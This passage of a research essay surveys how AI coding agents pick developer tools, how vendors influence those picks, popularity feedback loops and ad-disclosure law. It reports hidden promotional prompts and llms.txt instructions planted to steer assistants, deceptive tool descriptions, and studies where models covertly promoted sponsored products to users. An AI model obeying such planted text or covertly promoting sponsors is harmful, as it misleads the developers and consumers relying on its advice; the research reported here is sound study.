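Other vendors remove the sign-up step, which an agent often cannot complete alone. Cloudflare's *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026) announced in June that agents could publish software on its platform without signing up. The software stays online for 60 minutes, during which the user can take over the temporary account. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, argue that an agent that gets stuck at sign-up "may choose to deploy elsewhere". Cloudflare's command-line program now prints a message about this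 option when an agent without credentials tries to publish.

Willison (2026), in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, tried the feature with OpenAI's Codex and it worked. The message appears only after the agent has tried to use Cloudflare, so the feature is more likely to keep projects than to attract new ones. The wider case for easy sign-up rests mostly on weak evidence, namely the reasons included in models' recommendations, such as the generous free tier mentioned in Fable 5's recommendation of PostHog.

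Vendors can also pay to find out how often agents choose their products. One such service, Amplifying, sells reports on when agents pick a product, what they pick instead and why. It then repeats its test tasks after the vendor changes its documentation or tools. No independent study shows that agents choose a vendor's product more often after it uses such a service.

Small tests can also mislead vendors. Suppose an agent picks a product in 40 of 100 answers before a change and 50 of 100 after it. The true effect could plausibly be between a loss of 4 percentage points and a gain of 24. A vendor would need about 700 independent answers before the change and another 700 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 15% in the earlier example. The agent's maker might also update the model between the two tests, so the vendor should track some unrelated products for comparison.

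Public experiments could provide a baseline that no vendor pays for. Lulla and Zhang plan to tell Claude Code and Codex to use an existing library without naming one, then record which library each agent picks. They will treat the agents' preferences as systematic if, for most decision points, one library gets more than half of all picks and is the one each agent picks most often.

### Deliberate manipulation

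Some companies try to influence models in ways they hide from users. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 hidden promotional prompts from 31 companies, each meant to make an AI assistant remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including software and marketing. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. It reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that newer protections have stopped some of the behaviours.

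Open promotion aimed at models is still rare in llms.txt files. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files and found mild steering, such as "focus on these pages", in 3,793 (0.6%) and promotional instructions, such as "always recommend our product", in 102. Ten files appeared to contain attempts to take control of the model, but the researchers read them and judged only four to be real, all of them jokes or demonstrations by technically skilled people. The search matched fixed phrases, so it will have missed some cases.

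Faked popularity is more common. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) cites research that found millions of fake GitHub stars across thousands of projects between 2019 and 2024. The study itself found no evidence that such signals increase software downloads, but it warns that they could become more effective when agents choose and install packages with little human oversight. Tang and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for concern, because irrelevant claims of popularity led models away from the better research paper.

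Kong and colleagues provide the best available figures on altered reviews, because CORE rewrote seven reviews for each product. They did not test reviews and descriptions separately, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from the reviews. Wang's experiments show that sales language in deceptive tool descriptions can lead small models to pick a tool that cannot do the job.

Competitors may feel pressure to use such tricks even if they would prefer that nobody did. Puerto and colleagues cite work by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr in which hostile instructions on web pages produced a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but all are worse off when everyone attacks.

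Planting text in training data is the tactic with the least evidence. No published study appears to have measured whether a vendor can get a developer tool recommended by publishing promotional pages across the web. *BiasBusters* comes closest, finding that further training on text about one service made a small model pick that service more often. A vendor has far less control over what a model is trained on, since its pages would be a tiny part of a much larger collection. Training crawlers do fetch llms.txt files, accounting for 5.3% of the requests in Linehan's data, so promotional text can at least reach the companies that build models.

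### Where useful documentation ends

Vendors argue that writing for models serves users. If a developer has asked an agent to publish a website, a message that helps the agent get past a sign-up page also helps the developer. Stripe's warnings about outdated commands prevent broken payment code. Aggarwal and colleagues also argue on grounds of fairness that optimization could help small sites compete with large companies that dominate search results.

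Critics doubt that vendors stay within those limits. *Position* (2026) argues that GEO creates risks that researchers have neglected, and calls for rules on market concentration and disclosure. Google advises against writing specifically for AI search, says that seeking fake mentions is less useful than it seems, and treats mass-produced pages meant to manipulate AI answers as spam. Google has its own interest in discouraging GEO, because manipulation worsens its search results.

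Puerto and colleagues consider it acceptable for vendors to improve their own pages, but not to attack the model or a competitor. This standard clearly rules out hidden instructions. It also allows vendors to add statistics, but models that add statistics tend to make them up. Kong and colleagues checked the numbers in 400 rewritten descriptions against the product specifications. The check flagged all 80 descriptions written by the statistics method, and only six of the other 320. A vendor that uses a model to add statistics could publish false claims without hiding anything or intending to deceive.

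What a vendor tells a model therefore needs to be accurate and open for users to read. But a page can meet both standards and still be one-sided. Documentation helps a model recommend the right tool when it includes the product's limits and the cases where something else would be better. SQLite's checklist does this, even though it directs some users to competing databases.

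## Whether AI advice keeps popular tools popular

PostgreSQL had decades to gain users before developers could ask AI models about databases, but a tool released in 2026 has to win users while many developers already get advice, and much of their code, from models. Vale.Rocks' *AI is Stifling Tech Adoption*, an essay that reports tests from February 2025, argues that this holds new tools back because developers avoid tools that models know little about. Few people then write about those tools, so the next models learn little about them too.

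For a popular tool, the same loop would run the other way. Its many public examples would lead to better AI output, which would attract more users, who would publish more examples. This is a Matthew effect, in which an existing advantage grows. The loop works only if every step happens, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

### From more examples to better code

Gu et al. tested the first link with 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website of short programming exercises. Five models from 2024 and 2025 tried each problem in eight languages (a later version of the paper adds C), and the site's automatic judge accepted or rejected each first attempt. DeepSeek-V3 solved 79.81% of the problems in Python, 24.31% in Erlang and 20.82% in Racket. The table gives rounded scores for three of the models.

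| Language | GitHub projects with over 100 stars | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 80% | 68% | 42% |
| JavaScript | 172,000 | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79% | 69% | 46% |
| C++ | 85,000 | 79% | 69% | 42% |
| Go | 45,000 | 77% | 50% | 39% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71% | 52% | 24% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24% | 1% | 1% |
| Racket | 450 | 21% | 17% | 2% |

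DeepSeek-V3's scores differ little among the more popular languages but are much lower for the least popular. Python has about five times as many projects as Rust but scores only 9 points higher, while Rust has about 32 times as many as Erlang and scores 47 points higher. This suggests that extra examples help a language much more when it has few of them than when it has many. If the same is true of tools, the loop should hurt obscure tools more than it helps the market leader pull ahead of a strong second.

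The summary statistics exaggerate the difference. Gu et al. report that DeepSeek-V3's average gap between the four most popular languages and the other four is 49.6 points, but the scores above put it at about 30.

Gu et al. attribute the gap to training data, partly because most failures in niche languages were programs that would not compile. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, compile errors made up 95% of the failures in Erlang, but they also made up 79% in C++, a widely used language. Erlang and Racket also encourage a different style of programming from the other six languages, so rarity may not be the only reason models struggle with them.

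In a second experiment, Gu et al. had three AI programming tools build 17 ordinary applications, such as a library management system, with six combinations of frameworks. The researchers wrote no code and only passed error messages back to the AI. Established combinations, such as React with Express, usually worked within one to three attempts. Two other combinations, Svelte with FastAPI and SolidJS with Actix, often needed more than five attempts or never worked.

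Svelte and FastAPI each have roughly as many GitHub stars as Django, which did well, but far fewer questions on Stack Overflow. The results therefore fit the amount of public discussion better than the number of stars, as expected if the loop exists, but six combinations are too few to confirm this. The experiment also cannot show which framework a model would choose, because the prompts named the frameworks.

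Gu et al. are more cautious in the abstract of their 2026 ICLR conference paper than in their preprint. They write that the gap "suggests a feedback loop" and that AI is "not the sole driver of adoption". The final paper also leaves open how much AI adds to the advantages that popular tools already had.

### What newer models can do with unfamiliar tools

The gap between common and uncommon languages has shrunk since then, at least for the best models. Wu and colleagues gave newer models 100 programming-contest problems in four languages. The models worked as agents that could run tests and had up to 40 turns to fix their mistakes. The table shows how often they wrote a program that passed every test, and how much text they wrote for each language compared with Python, after adjusting for problem difficulty.

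| Language | Solved by GPT-5.5 | Text written by GPT-5.5 | Solved by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Text written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 100% | 1.00 | 92% | 1.00 |
| Java | 99% | 1.30 | 96% | 1.18 |
| Rust | 98% | 1.36 | 96% | 1.16 |
| OCaml | 97% | 1.30 | 95% | 1.28 |

A developer who picks OCaml now gets about the same success rate from AI, though the model needs to write a little more text. The amount of extra text does not closely match how rare a language is in training data. Wu and colleagues note that one large public collection of code contains about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less of OCaml, yet GPT-5.5 needed as much extra text for Java as for OCaml.

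Part of the improvement on Gu et al.'s results comes from letting the agent see compile errors and correct them. Coding agents normally work this way, so the newer test is closer to how people use AI in 2026. A gap remains for Gemma, a small open model in the same study, which solved 84% of the problems in Python and 62% in OCaml.

On larger tasks, too, agents do not always do better in more popular languages. *LoLBench* (2026) asks agents to build substantial parts of existing software, and they did better in Python, C, C++ and Rust than in Java, Go and TypeScript. If popularity alone determined performance, they would have done better in Java than in Rust, which is far less widely used. This evidence is weak, however, because the typical agent completed no tasks in six of the seven language groups.

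Languages that are almost absent from the training data are harder for models. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four older models on Gleam and MoonBit, whose first stable versions came out in 2024. On the hardest set of problems, the models solved 59% to 89% in Python and Java, 27% to 84% in five less common languages such as R and Lua, and at most 1% in the two new ones. Further training of open models on the little public code available raised the success rate in the new languages to about 15%, and a more elaborate method raised it to over 25%.

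The strongest agents of 2026 can do much better by learning as they work. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on four esoteric languages, such as Brainfuck, that almost nobody uses for real software. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 99.7% of the problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Among the cheaper or weaker models, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 only 11.3%.

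The two strongest agents often avoided writing the unfamiliar language directly by writing a Python program that generated the code. When the researchers banned this method for Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 went from solving 64 of 80 problems to solving 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The agents' success in a rare language therefore depended largely on their skill in Python. This method may help less with a new database or web framework, where the difficulty is knowing how the product behaves.

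The strength of the first link therefore now depends largely on price. A company that pays for the best agent can use an uncommon tool with little loss, while a student on a free plan may find that only the popular one works. Even with the best agents, using a rare tool can be expensive on large projects. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, a first working chess engine typically cost an estimated $2 to $30 in a mainstream language, compared with about $60 to $480 in the more difficult languages. Those languages were often both rare and badly suited to chess, so rarity explains only part of the difference.

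### When familiarity is a good reason to choose a tool

A developer who picks a tool because AI handles it well may be making a sound decision. If two web frameworks meet the requirements, and an agent gets one working on the first attempt and the other on the sixth, the first will usually take less work to build with and maintain. Developers weighed documentation and available help in the same way long before AI. On this view, recommending the familiar framework is good advice, and the loop that keeps it popular reflects a real advantage.

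The case for recommending a popular tool is weaker if its advantage comes only from its existing popularity. Developers can each choose sensibly and still, as a group, prevent a better, newer tool from getting the examples it needs, because no single developer has much reason to put in the effort of trying it.

Simon Willison had expected agents to push everyone towards well-established technology, but he no longer finds that they do. *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all* (Willison, 2026) describes his excellent results with his own brand-new tools when he tells the agent to run each tool's help command first. He also finds that agents work well in projects whose libraries are too new or too private to have been in the training data, because the agents study the existing code and test their own changes. Some projects, including Supabase and Prisma, now publish "skills", packages of instructions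 that help an agent use their products.

This is one experienced programmer's account, but the newer tests support it for strong models. If agents can use an unknown tool nearly as well as a popular one, popularity is a poor reason to choose a tool.

Willison chose the tools himself and told the agent about them, and he treats what models recommend as a separate question. An agent that could use a new library perfectly after reading its manual may still install an older one if nobody mentions the new one. As models improve, the tools they choose by default may come to matter more to the feedback loop than the quality of their code.

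A new library may gain more from code that agents can reuse than from another page of explanation. Sharma and colleagues found that written advice on the winning strategy hardly helped the weaker agents. When the researchers also supplied working helper code, but no solutions, Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 64, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53. Haiku 4.5 still solved only 7.

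### From better code to more users

Better AI-generated code for popular tools would help keep them popular only if developers responded by using those tools more. The evidence that developers do this is mostly indirect.

Vale.Rocks asked four chat assistants, three times each, to create a web app of any kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4o used React and Tailwind CSS, a styling framework, every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash used neither, and DeepSeek-V3's choices varied. Vale.Rocks expects beginners to accept whatever the assistant first produces. That is plausible, but the test included no beginners.

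A default can also spread for reasons other than how often a tool appears in training data. When Vale.Rocks asked Claude for an app in Svelte, Claude replied that its preview window supported only certain technologies and offered React instead. A user who wants to see the app immediately has a reason to accept React, no matter how often Svelte appeared in the training data.

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) observed 14 developers at work and judged that 56.4% of their interactions with AI involved a cognitive bias. Instant gratification, the pull of a quick result, affected 19.3% of the interactions, and suggester preference, which concerns who or what made a suggestion, affected 12.6%. These habits could lead people to keep an agent's default, but the study did not measure which libraries or frameworks the developers adopted. The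 percentages are also uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers relied on their own judgment of what counts as bias.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) analysed more than 80 million contributions to open-source Python projects and found that AI use led programmers to try more new libraries and new combinations of libraries. This is evidence against the idea that AI simply confines programmers to tools they already know. But a library that is new to one programmer may already be very popular with others. If AI introduces a thousand people to pandas, each of them uses a wider range of tools, while the tools used across the community become more alike.

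Downloads are the most obvious measure of adoption, but they are hard to interpret. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) shows that weekly downloads of Tailwind rose steadily as AI coding spread. AI recommendations may have contributed, but so may the other things that make a successful framework grow. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare Tailwind with a similar framework that models rarely recommend.

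New tools can still grow quickly. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) tracked installations through Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Bruno, an open-source tool for testing online services, went from almost no installations to 75,820 a year. That was 54% as many as Postman, its established commercial rival, whose installations also rose. People usually choose desktop programs like these for themselves, so Bruno's growth is weak evidence about the libraries that agents install.

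The supply of new tools has also grown. On PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, the number of new packages grew by 26% a year before ChatGPT, 1% a year from December 2022 to January 2025, and 23% a year after coding agents arrived in February 2025. On the equivalent registry for Rust, growth over the same periods went from 39% to 19% and then to 123%. Malo and colleagues warn that spam and changes to the registries' rules could explain some of this. The counts also don't measure whether anyone uses the new packages. A new library may be harder to get noticed because of agents, even if they make it easier to publish.

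### From more users to more examples

Wider adoption of a library used to lead almost automatically to more public questions about it, and the answers became material for later readers and models.

According to Malo and colleagues, programmers asked about 113,000 new questions a month on Stack Overflow in 2022 and only 986 in September 2026. The number had already fallen by 37% between 2017 and 2022, so AI doesn't explain the whole decline. But Koren and colleagues cite research that attributes a fall of about 25% within six months to ChatGPT, based on a comparison with similar sites whose users had limited access to it.

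The decline could help older tools. A library from 2015 has years of public answers that models can keep learning from, while one from 2026 will collect very few on Stack Overflow, even if it succeeds. Its makers can publish documentation and examples, but these rarely cover the thousands of odd problems users run into. But the old answers gradually become outdated, so the older tools' advantage may not last.

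AI-written code may be replacing those public answers. In September 2026, Malo and colleagues found 16.46 million public commits, or saved sets of code changes, that credited an AI tool, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. If AI companies train on this code, an agent that picks the same library in a thousand projects adds a thousand examples of it to the training data. Later models could then learn the agent's default choice even if no person preferred that library. Companies may filter out AI-written code or give it less weight, but they publish too little about their training data for outsiders to tell.

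AI advice may also hurt the people who maintain the tools. Many open-source projects are free and rely on people reading their documentation, because some readers may later pay for an add-on, hire the maintainer or report a bug. Koren and colleagues quote Tailwind's creator as saying that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, even though the framework was more popular than ever. AI advice may have increased Tailwind's use while reducing the income that pays for its maintenance.

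Koren and colleagues built an economic model of this problem. Developers pay to create a package, discover how good it is, and share it only if the expected rewards cover the cost of sharing it. AI makes software cheaper to build, which encourages new packages. It also lets people use a package without visiting its site or contacting its maintainer, which reduces the rewards. If maintainers earn only from direct contact with users, the second effect outweighs the first in the long run, and people share fewer packages. If AI only helps professional developers write software, and users still deal directly with maintainers, people share more.

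So far, the number of new packages in the registries is rising, and the predicted decline in sharing has yet to appear in these counts. The model could still be right, because it describes a long-run outcome and the decline could affect maintenance before new releases.

### A model with two equally good tools

Simple arithmetic shows when the loop could lock in a leader. Suppose tools A and B are equally good, and A currently has a share s of the market. AI makes a fraction a of all new choices, and picks A at this rate:

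r = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

The formula squares the odds between the two tools, as a temperature of 0.5 does to a model's probabilities. If A has 60% of the market, its odds are 3 to 2. Squaring makes them 9 to 4, so the AI picks A 69% of the time. Everyone else splits evenly between the tools, which gives A's next share:

next share = (1 − a)/2 + a × r

Each round stands for a new generation of models, trained on the choices of the previous round. The table shows A's share over successive rounds, starting at 60%, for three values of a.

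| Round | AI makes 40% of choices | AI makes 60% of choices | AI makes 80% of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 58% | 62% | 65% |
| 2 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| 3 | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| 5 | 53% | 68% | 88% |
| Long run | 50% | 72% | 89% |

The tipping point is a = 0.5. To see why, let L be A's lead, meaning its share minus B's. The two formulas combine into:

next lead = 2aL / (1 + L²)

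When the lead is small, L² is close to zero and each round multiplies the lead by about 2a. The lead therefore shrinks if AI makes less than half of the choices and grows if it makes more. As the lead grows, L² increases and slows further growth, until the lead settles at √(2a − 1). With a = 0.8, that is about 0.77, or a split of about 89% to 11%. Because the tools are equally good, the winner is whichever was ahead at the start.

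The result would matter more if B were the better tool. Suppose people who choose for themselves pick B 70% of the time, and A starts with 80% of the market. If AI makes 80% of the choices, A settles at about 83%. If AI makes 40% of them, A falls to about 20%, because enough people still choose for themselves for the better tool to win.

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of any real market. The tipping point depends on the assumptions that AI squares the odds and that people split evenly between the tools. If AI only matched the current shares, every lead would shrink as long as people made some of the choices. If AI still squared the odds but people chose each tool in proportion to its current share, any lead would grow towards 100%, however few choices AI made.

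The model also leaves out everything before the previous round. Real training data includes decades of old text, which would slow any change and could protect a formerly leading tool for some time after people had moved on.

Nobody has measured a, the fraction of tool choices left to AI. It differs from the fraction of developers who use AI, because a developer who asks an agent to add a page to a React project has already chosen React. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found files left by coding agents in about 12% of the GitHub projects it examined, but these files don't show who chose the projects' tools. Twist and Zhang found that agents rarely add dependencies to established projects, so the fraction probably depends on the kind of work. It could be above half for beginners' new web apps and close to zero for long-running banking systems.

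### Newer tools that agents already prefer

In the two-tool model, AI always favours the current leader. Real agents sometimes do the opposite. Recent Claude models, for example, chose Drizzle over the older Prisma and Vitest over Jest. This is the best evidence against a simple loop, because agents that just repeated whatever had the most text would rarely choose newer tools over ones with years of examples.

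The success of Drizzle and Vitest does not show that markets will stay open to new tools. Both appeared before coding agents were common, so they had time to win over developers who wrote about them. A tool released now may not get that chance. Agents could also entrench Drizzle and Vitest. If most new projects start with Vitest because an agent chose it, a later rival will face the same problem that Jest's rivals once did, possibly with fewer people looking for an alternative.

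An AI agent can also write a feature itself instead of choosing either a popular or an obscure tool. Malo and colleagues cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because coding agents let it build what it needed in-house. Popular and obscure vendors could both lose customers this way, even if their relative popularity stayed the same.

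Vale.Rocks suggests testing the loop by comparing changes in system prompts with downloads of the tools they name, but warns that many other things affect downloads. A sudden change in a model's defaults could provide a cleaner test. Claude shifted from Prisma to Drizzle over three model releases with known dates, so researchers could check whether Drizzle's share of new projects grew faster after each release among those built with Claude Code than among similar projects built with other agents or by hand. They would have to exclude projects whose owners had asked for Drizzle, and then see whether people who had never used Claude Code also adopted it.

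## What must be disclosed about vendor influence

When an agent recommends a database, the developer usually cannot tell whether somebody paid for the recommendation, whether the agent's maker owns part of the product, or whether the database's name just appeared often in the training text. Different people know about each of these influences, and different rules apply to each.

| Influence | Who knows about it | Who could disclose it | Rules that may apply |
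|---|---|---|---|
| Paid placement | The advertiser and whoever sells the placement | The assistant's maker, or the operator of an outside tool | Advertising and consumer law in the US and EU |
| The model maker's own commercial ties | The model maker and its partners | The model maker | US law on deception, and EU limits on self-preferencing by a few large companies |
| Unpaid optimization | The vendor that edited its pages | The vendor, while the agent's maker can show which pages the model read | Rules against false or misleading claims |
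| Training frequency | Possibly nobody, though the model maker could count | The model maker | An EU duty to summarise training content, without counts for each product |

### Company policies on advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By 21 October it offered them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Software vendors are obvious customers, since OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) mentions choosing software for a business as one use of ChatGPT.

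In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, and that it labels them as sponsored and separates them visually from the reply. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads. Adults on the Free and Go plans can see ads, while the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans have none. The policy does not mention Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system selects ads and a separate one writes replies.

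Outsiders can see where ChatGPT places ads, and one audit found that they do appear below the reply. Checking that the ads don't change the reply is much harder. Researchers could ask ChatGPT the same database questions before and after a vendor starts advertising, on plans with and without ads. If ChatGPT began picking the vendor more often only on the plans with ads, OpenAI would need to explain the difference.

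Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* says that Claude will remain free of ads. Users will not see sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers will not influence replies, and Claude will not include third-party product placements that users did not ask for. Anthropic argues that users should not have to wonder whether a recommendation has a commercial motive, and that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company depends on the revenue. Anthropic says it would explain its reasons if it changed the policy.

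Both promises are about advertisers, so they leave out products the companies own. Claude Code chose Anthropic's Bun far more often than Codex did, and only Codex chose OpenAI's Statsig. Neither result would break the company's advertising policy, even if ownership caused it.

Other companies mix ads and answers to varying degrees. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that in May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot showed paid ads separately from its replies and Google sold ads in its AI search products. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) adds Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus to the list and dates Perplexity's first experiments with ads to 2024. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026), Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini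 app, a statement that left room to add them later.

### Ads that arrive through an agent's tools

An agent can also pick up ads from the outside tools it calls, whatever its maker's policy. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for ads in servers that use the Model Context Protocol. In November 2026 they examined 101,363 publicly reachable servers that required no password and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). Among 122,656 packages that people install on their own computers, they found 52 that serve ads.

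Advertising of this kind is rare but poorly labelled. Pouryousef and colleagues collected 6,499 ads and checked each for five pieces of information, including a sponsored label and the advertiser's name. Only 9.3% had an explicit label, and 42.2% had none of the five. About 65% of the links hid their destination, often behind a redirect on the server operator's own site.

Even a good label may never reach the developer, because it arrives as text in the model's context and the model can leave it out of its answer. Operators also have a reason not to label sponsored items. Pouryousef and colleagues cite two experiments, one of them Wang's, in which agents were less likely to pick an item marked "Sponsored".

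Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching standard fields to each paid result that state the advertiser, the commercial relationship, the reason for showing the ad and the real destination of the link. The program that runs the agent could then display these fields itself, without relying on the model. They want the fields in the protocol because server operators, not advertising networks, insert at least half of the ads. An operator could still leave the fields empty, but an auditor could check them against the commission codes in the links.

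The count is a lower bound, since another 159,724 servers required credentials and many tools never responded. The examples mostly involve shopping, and the researchers give no separate figure for developer tools. However, they also confirmed 173 advertising networks aimed at agents and AI applications, and a few appear to target programmers, judging by names such as opencode-ads and TermAds.

### United States: deception and endorsements

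Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The FTC's December 2015 policy statement applies this standard to ads that look like independent content. If a vendor pays an assistant's maker to recommend its database, and the recommendation appears as ordinary advice, the FTC would have a strong argument that the maker must clearly disclose the payment. In a 2023 blog post, FTC staff advised companies to distinguish paid from unpaid content in AI answers, but staff advice is not binding.

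The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, are more relevant to a model maker's own ties. They call for clear disclosure of any connection between an endorser and a seller that the audience would not expect and that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement. The Guides explain how the FTC interprets Section 5 and do not create separate duties. People who use Claude Code probably expect it to recommend Anthropic's models, but fewer will know that Anthropic owns Bun.

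It is unclear whether the Guides cover this case, and they appear to be untested on coding agents. They define an endorsement as a promotional message that people are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. An agent's choice of its maker's product might count if users regard the agent as an independent adviser. But an agent that installs the product without comment may not have sent any message.

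Unpaid optimization is legal in itself, but a vendor that publishes false claims can violate Section 5 whether its reader is a person or a model. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has also banned fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and buying or selling fake indicators of social media influence for commercial purposes. A real seller that rewrote its customers' reviews, as the CORE method did in an experiment, would run a serious risk of violating these rules. Whether the FTC rule covers fake GitHub stars depends on whether a star counts as an indicator of social media influence, which also appears to be untested.

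### European Union: labels, ranking and self-preference

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label ads and tell users on whose behalf each ad appears, who paid for it if that is someone else, and the main reasons they are seeing it. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and distributes it to the public, so an AI assistant replying privately to one developer fits that definition poorly. The Act also counts something as an ad only if somebody pays to promote it, so Article 26 does not cover an unpaid llms.txt file or a well-written manual.

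The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fills part of the gap. It bans search results that conceal paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. Services that let people search for products from different sellers must also explain the main parameters behind the ranking, though online search engines are exempt from this duty. The definition of ranking applies whatever technology is used, which could include a language model, but a court would have to decide whether an assistant's reply is a search result. The Directive also protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. It could help a student building a hobby project, but not a developer choosing a database for a bank.

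The Digital Markets Act comes closest to addressing the problem of model makers that favour their own services. Article 6(5) forbids a "gatekeeper", a very large company that the European Commission has designated, from ranking its own products above similar ones from other companies. The Act's definition of ranking expressly includes virtual assistants and applies even when the user sees only one result, so an AI model that names a single cloud provider fits it well.

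However, the ban applies only to the services that the Commission lists for each gatekeeper. In 2023 and 2024 the Commission designated seven gatekeepers, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and it listed no virtual assistants or cloud services. In November 2025 it opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. Google Search is listed, so an AI answer there that favoured Google Cloud might break the ban, but the same recommendation from a Google coding agent in a developer's terminal probably would not. VIBench found excess use of Google's services in code from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it tested the model outside Google Search.

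The EU's AI Act addresses how often a tool appears in training data only indirectly. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the official template, companies list the types of data used and the web domains that supplied the most text, normally the top 10%. A reader might learn that a large programming forum was a major source, but not that PostgreSQL appeared in the text twenty times as often as a rival.

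Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. A developer who has installed a coding agent already knows it is an AI system, and the article does not require the agent's maker to disclose why the agent favours a product.

### Whether people notice and whether labels help

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five AI models from 2025, which either listed sponsored books first with neutral descriptions or actively promoted them.

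The last column of the table shows each participant's score, which is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
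| AI told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The model's arguments had a much larger effect than placing a sponsored book first, which made little difference. The models were more likely to persuade people when they added warnings about the other books or described those books briefly and flatly. A developer could encounter the same technique in a sentence such as "SQLite may not scale", which is true of some projects but irrelevant to many.

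In a study by Salvi and colleagues, labels and a warning lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still help, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The comparison is also less certain because the labelled version ran about three weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. A stronger reason to doubt that labels work is that some models presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality.

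*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, and most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative after a gentle instruction from the operator. These results suggest that many models would comply if a company told them to promote a sponsor's products. They do not describe ads in ChatGPT, which OpenAI says stay outside the reply and do not affect it.

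Disclosing a chatbot's instructions worked better than just labeling it as AI in an experiment on political persuasion. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without a label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, it rose by 13.1. When participants could also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal, support rose by 6.3.

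Almost everyone remembered the AI label, but it gave them no new information, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI system. The instructions did give them new information. This difference may explain why the warning in the book study achieved so little, since it disclosed that the chatbot would promote some books but not how it would argue for them. The two studies differ in too many ways to be sure, and nobody seems to have run either test with developers choosing software.

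A label can also lower people's opinion of a system without much reducing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with an AI system that flattered them. Warnings about the flattery slightly reduced their trust in the system but had little effect on how far they followed its advice.

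### What an agent could say when it installs a database

Suppose a developer asks for an application to track customers' orders, which several clerks will edit at once over a network. The agent installs PostgreSQL and rents space for it from Harborbase, a hosting company invented for this example. It could then display this notice:

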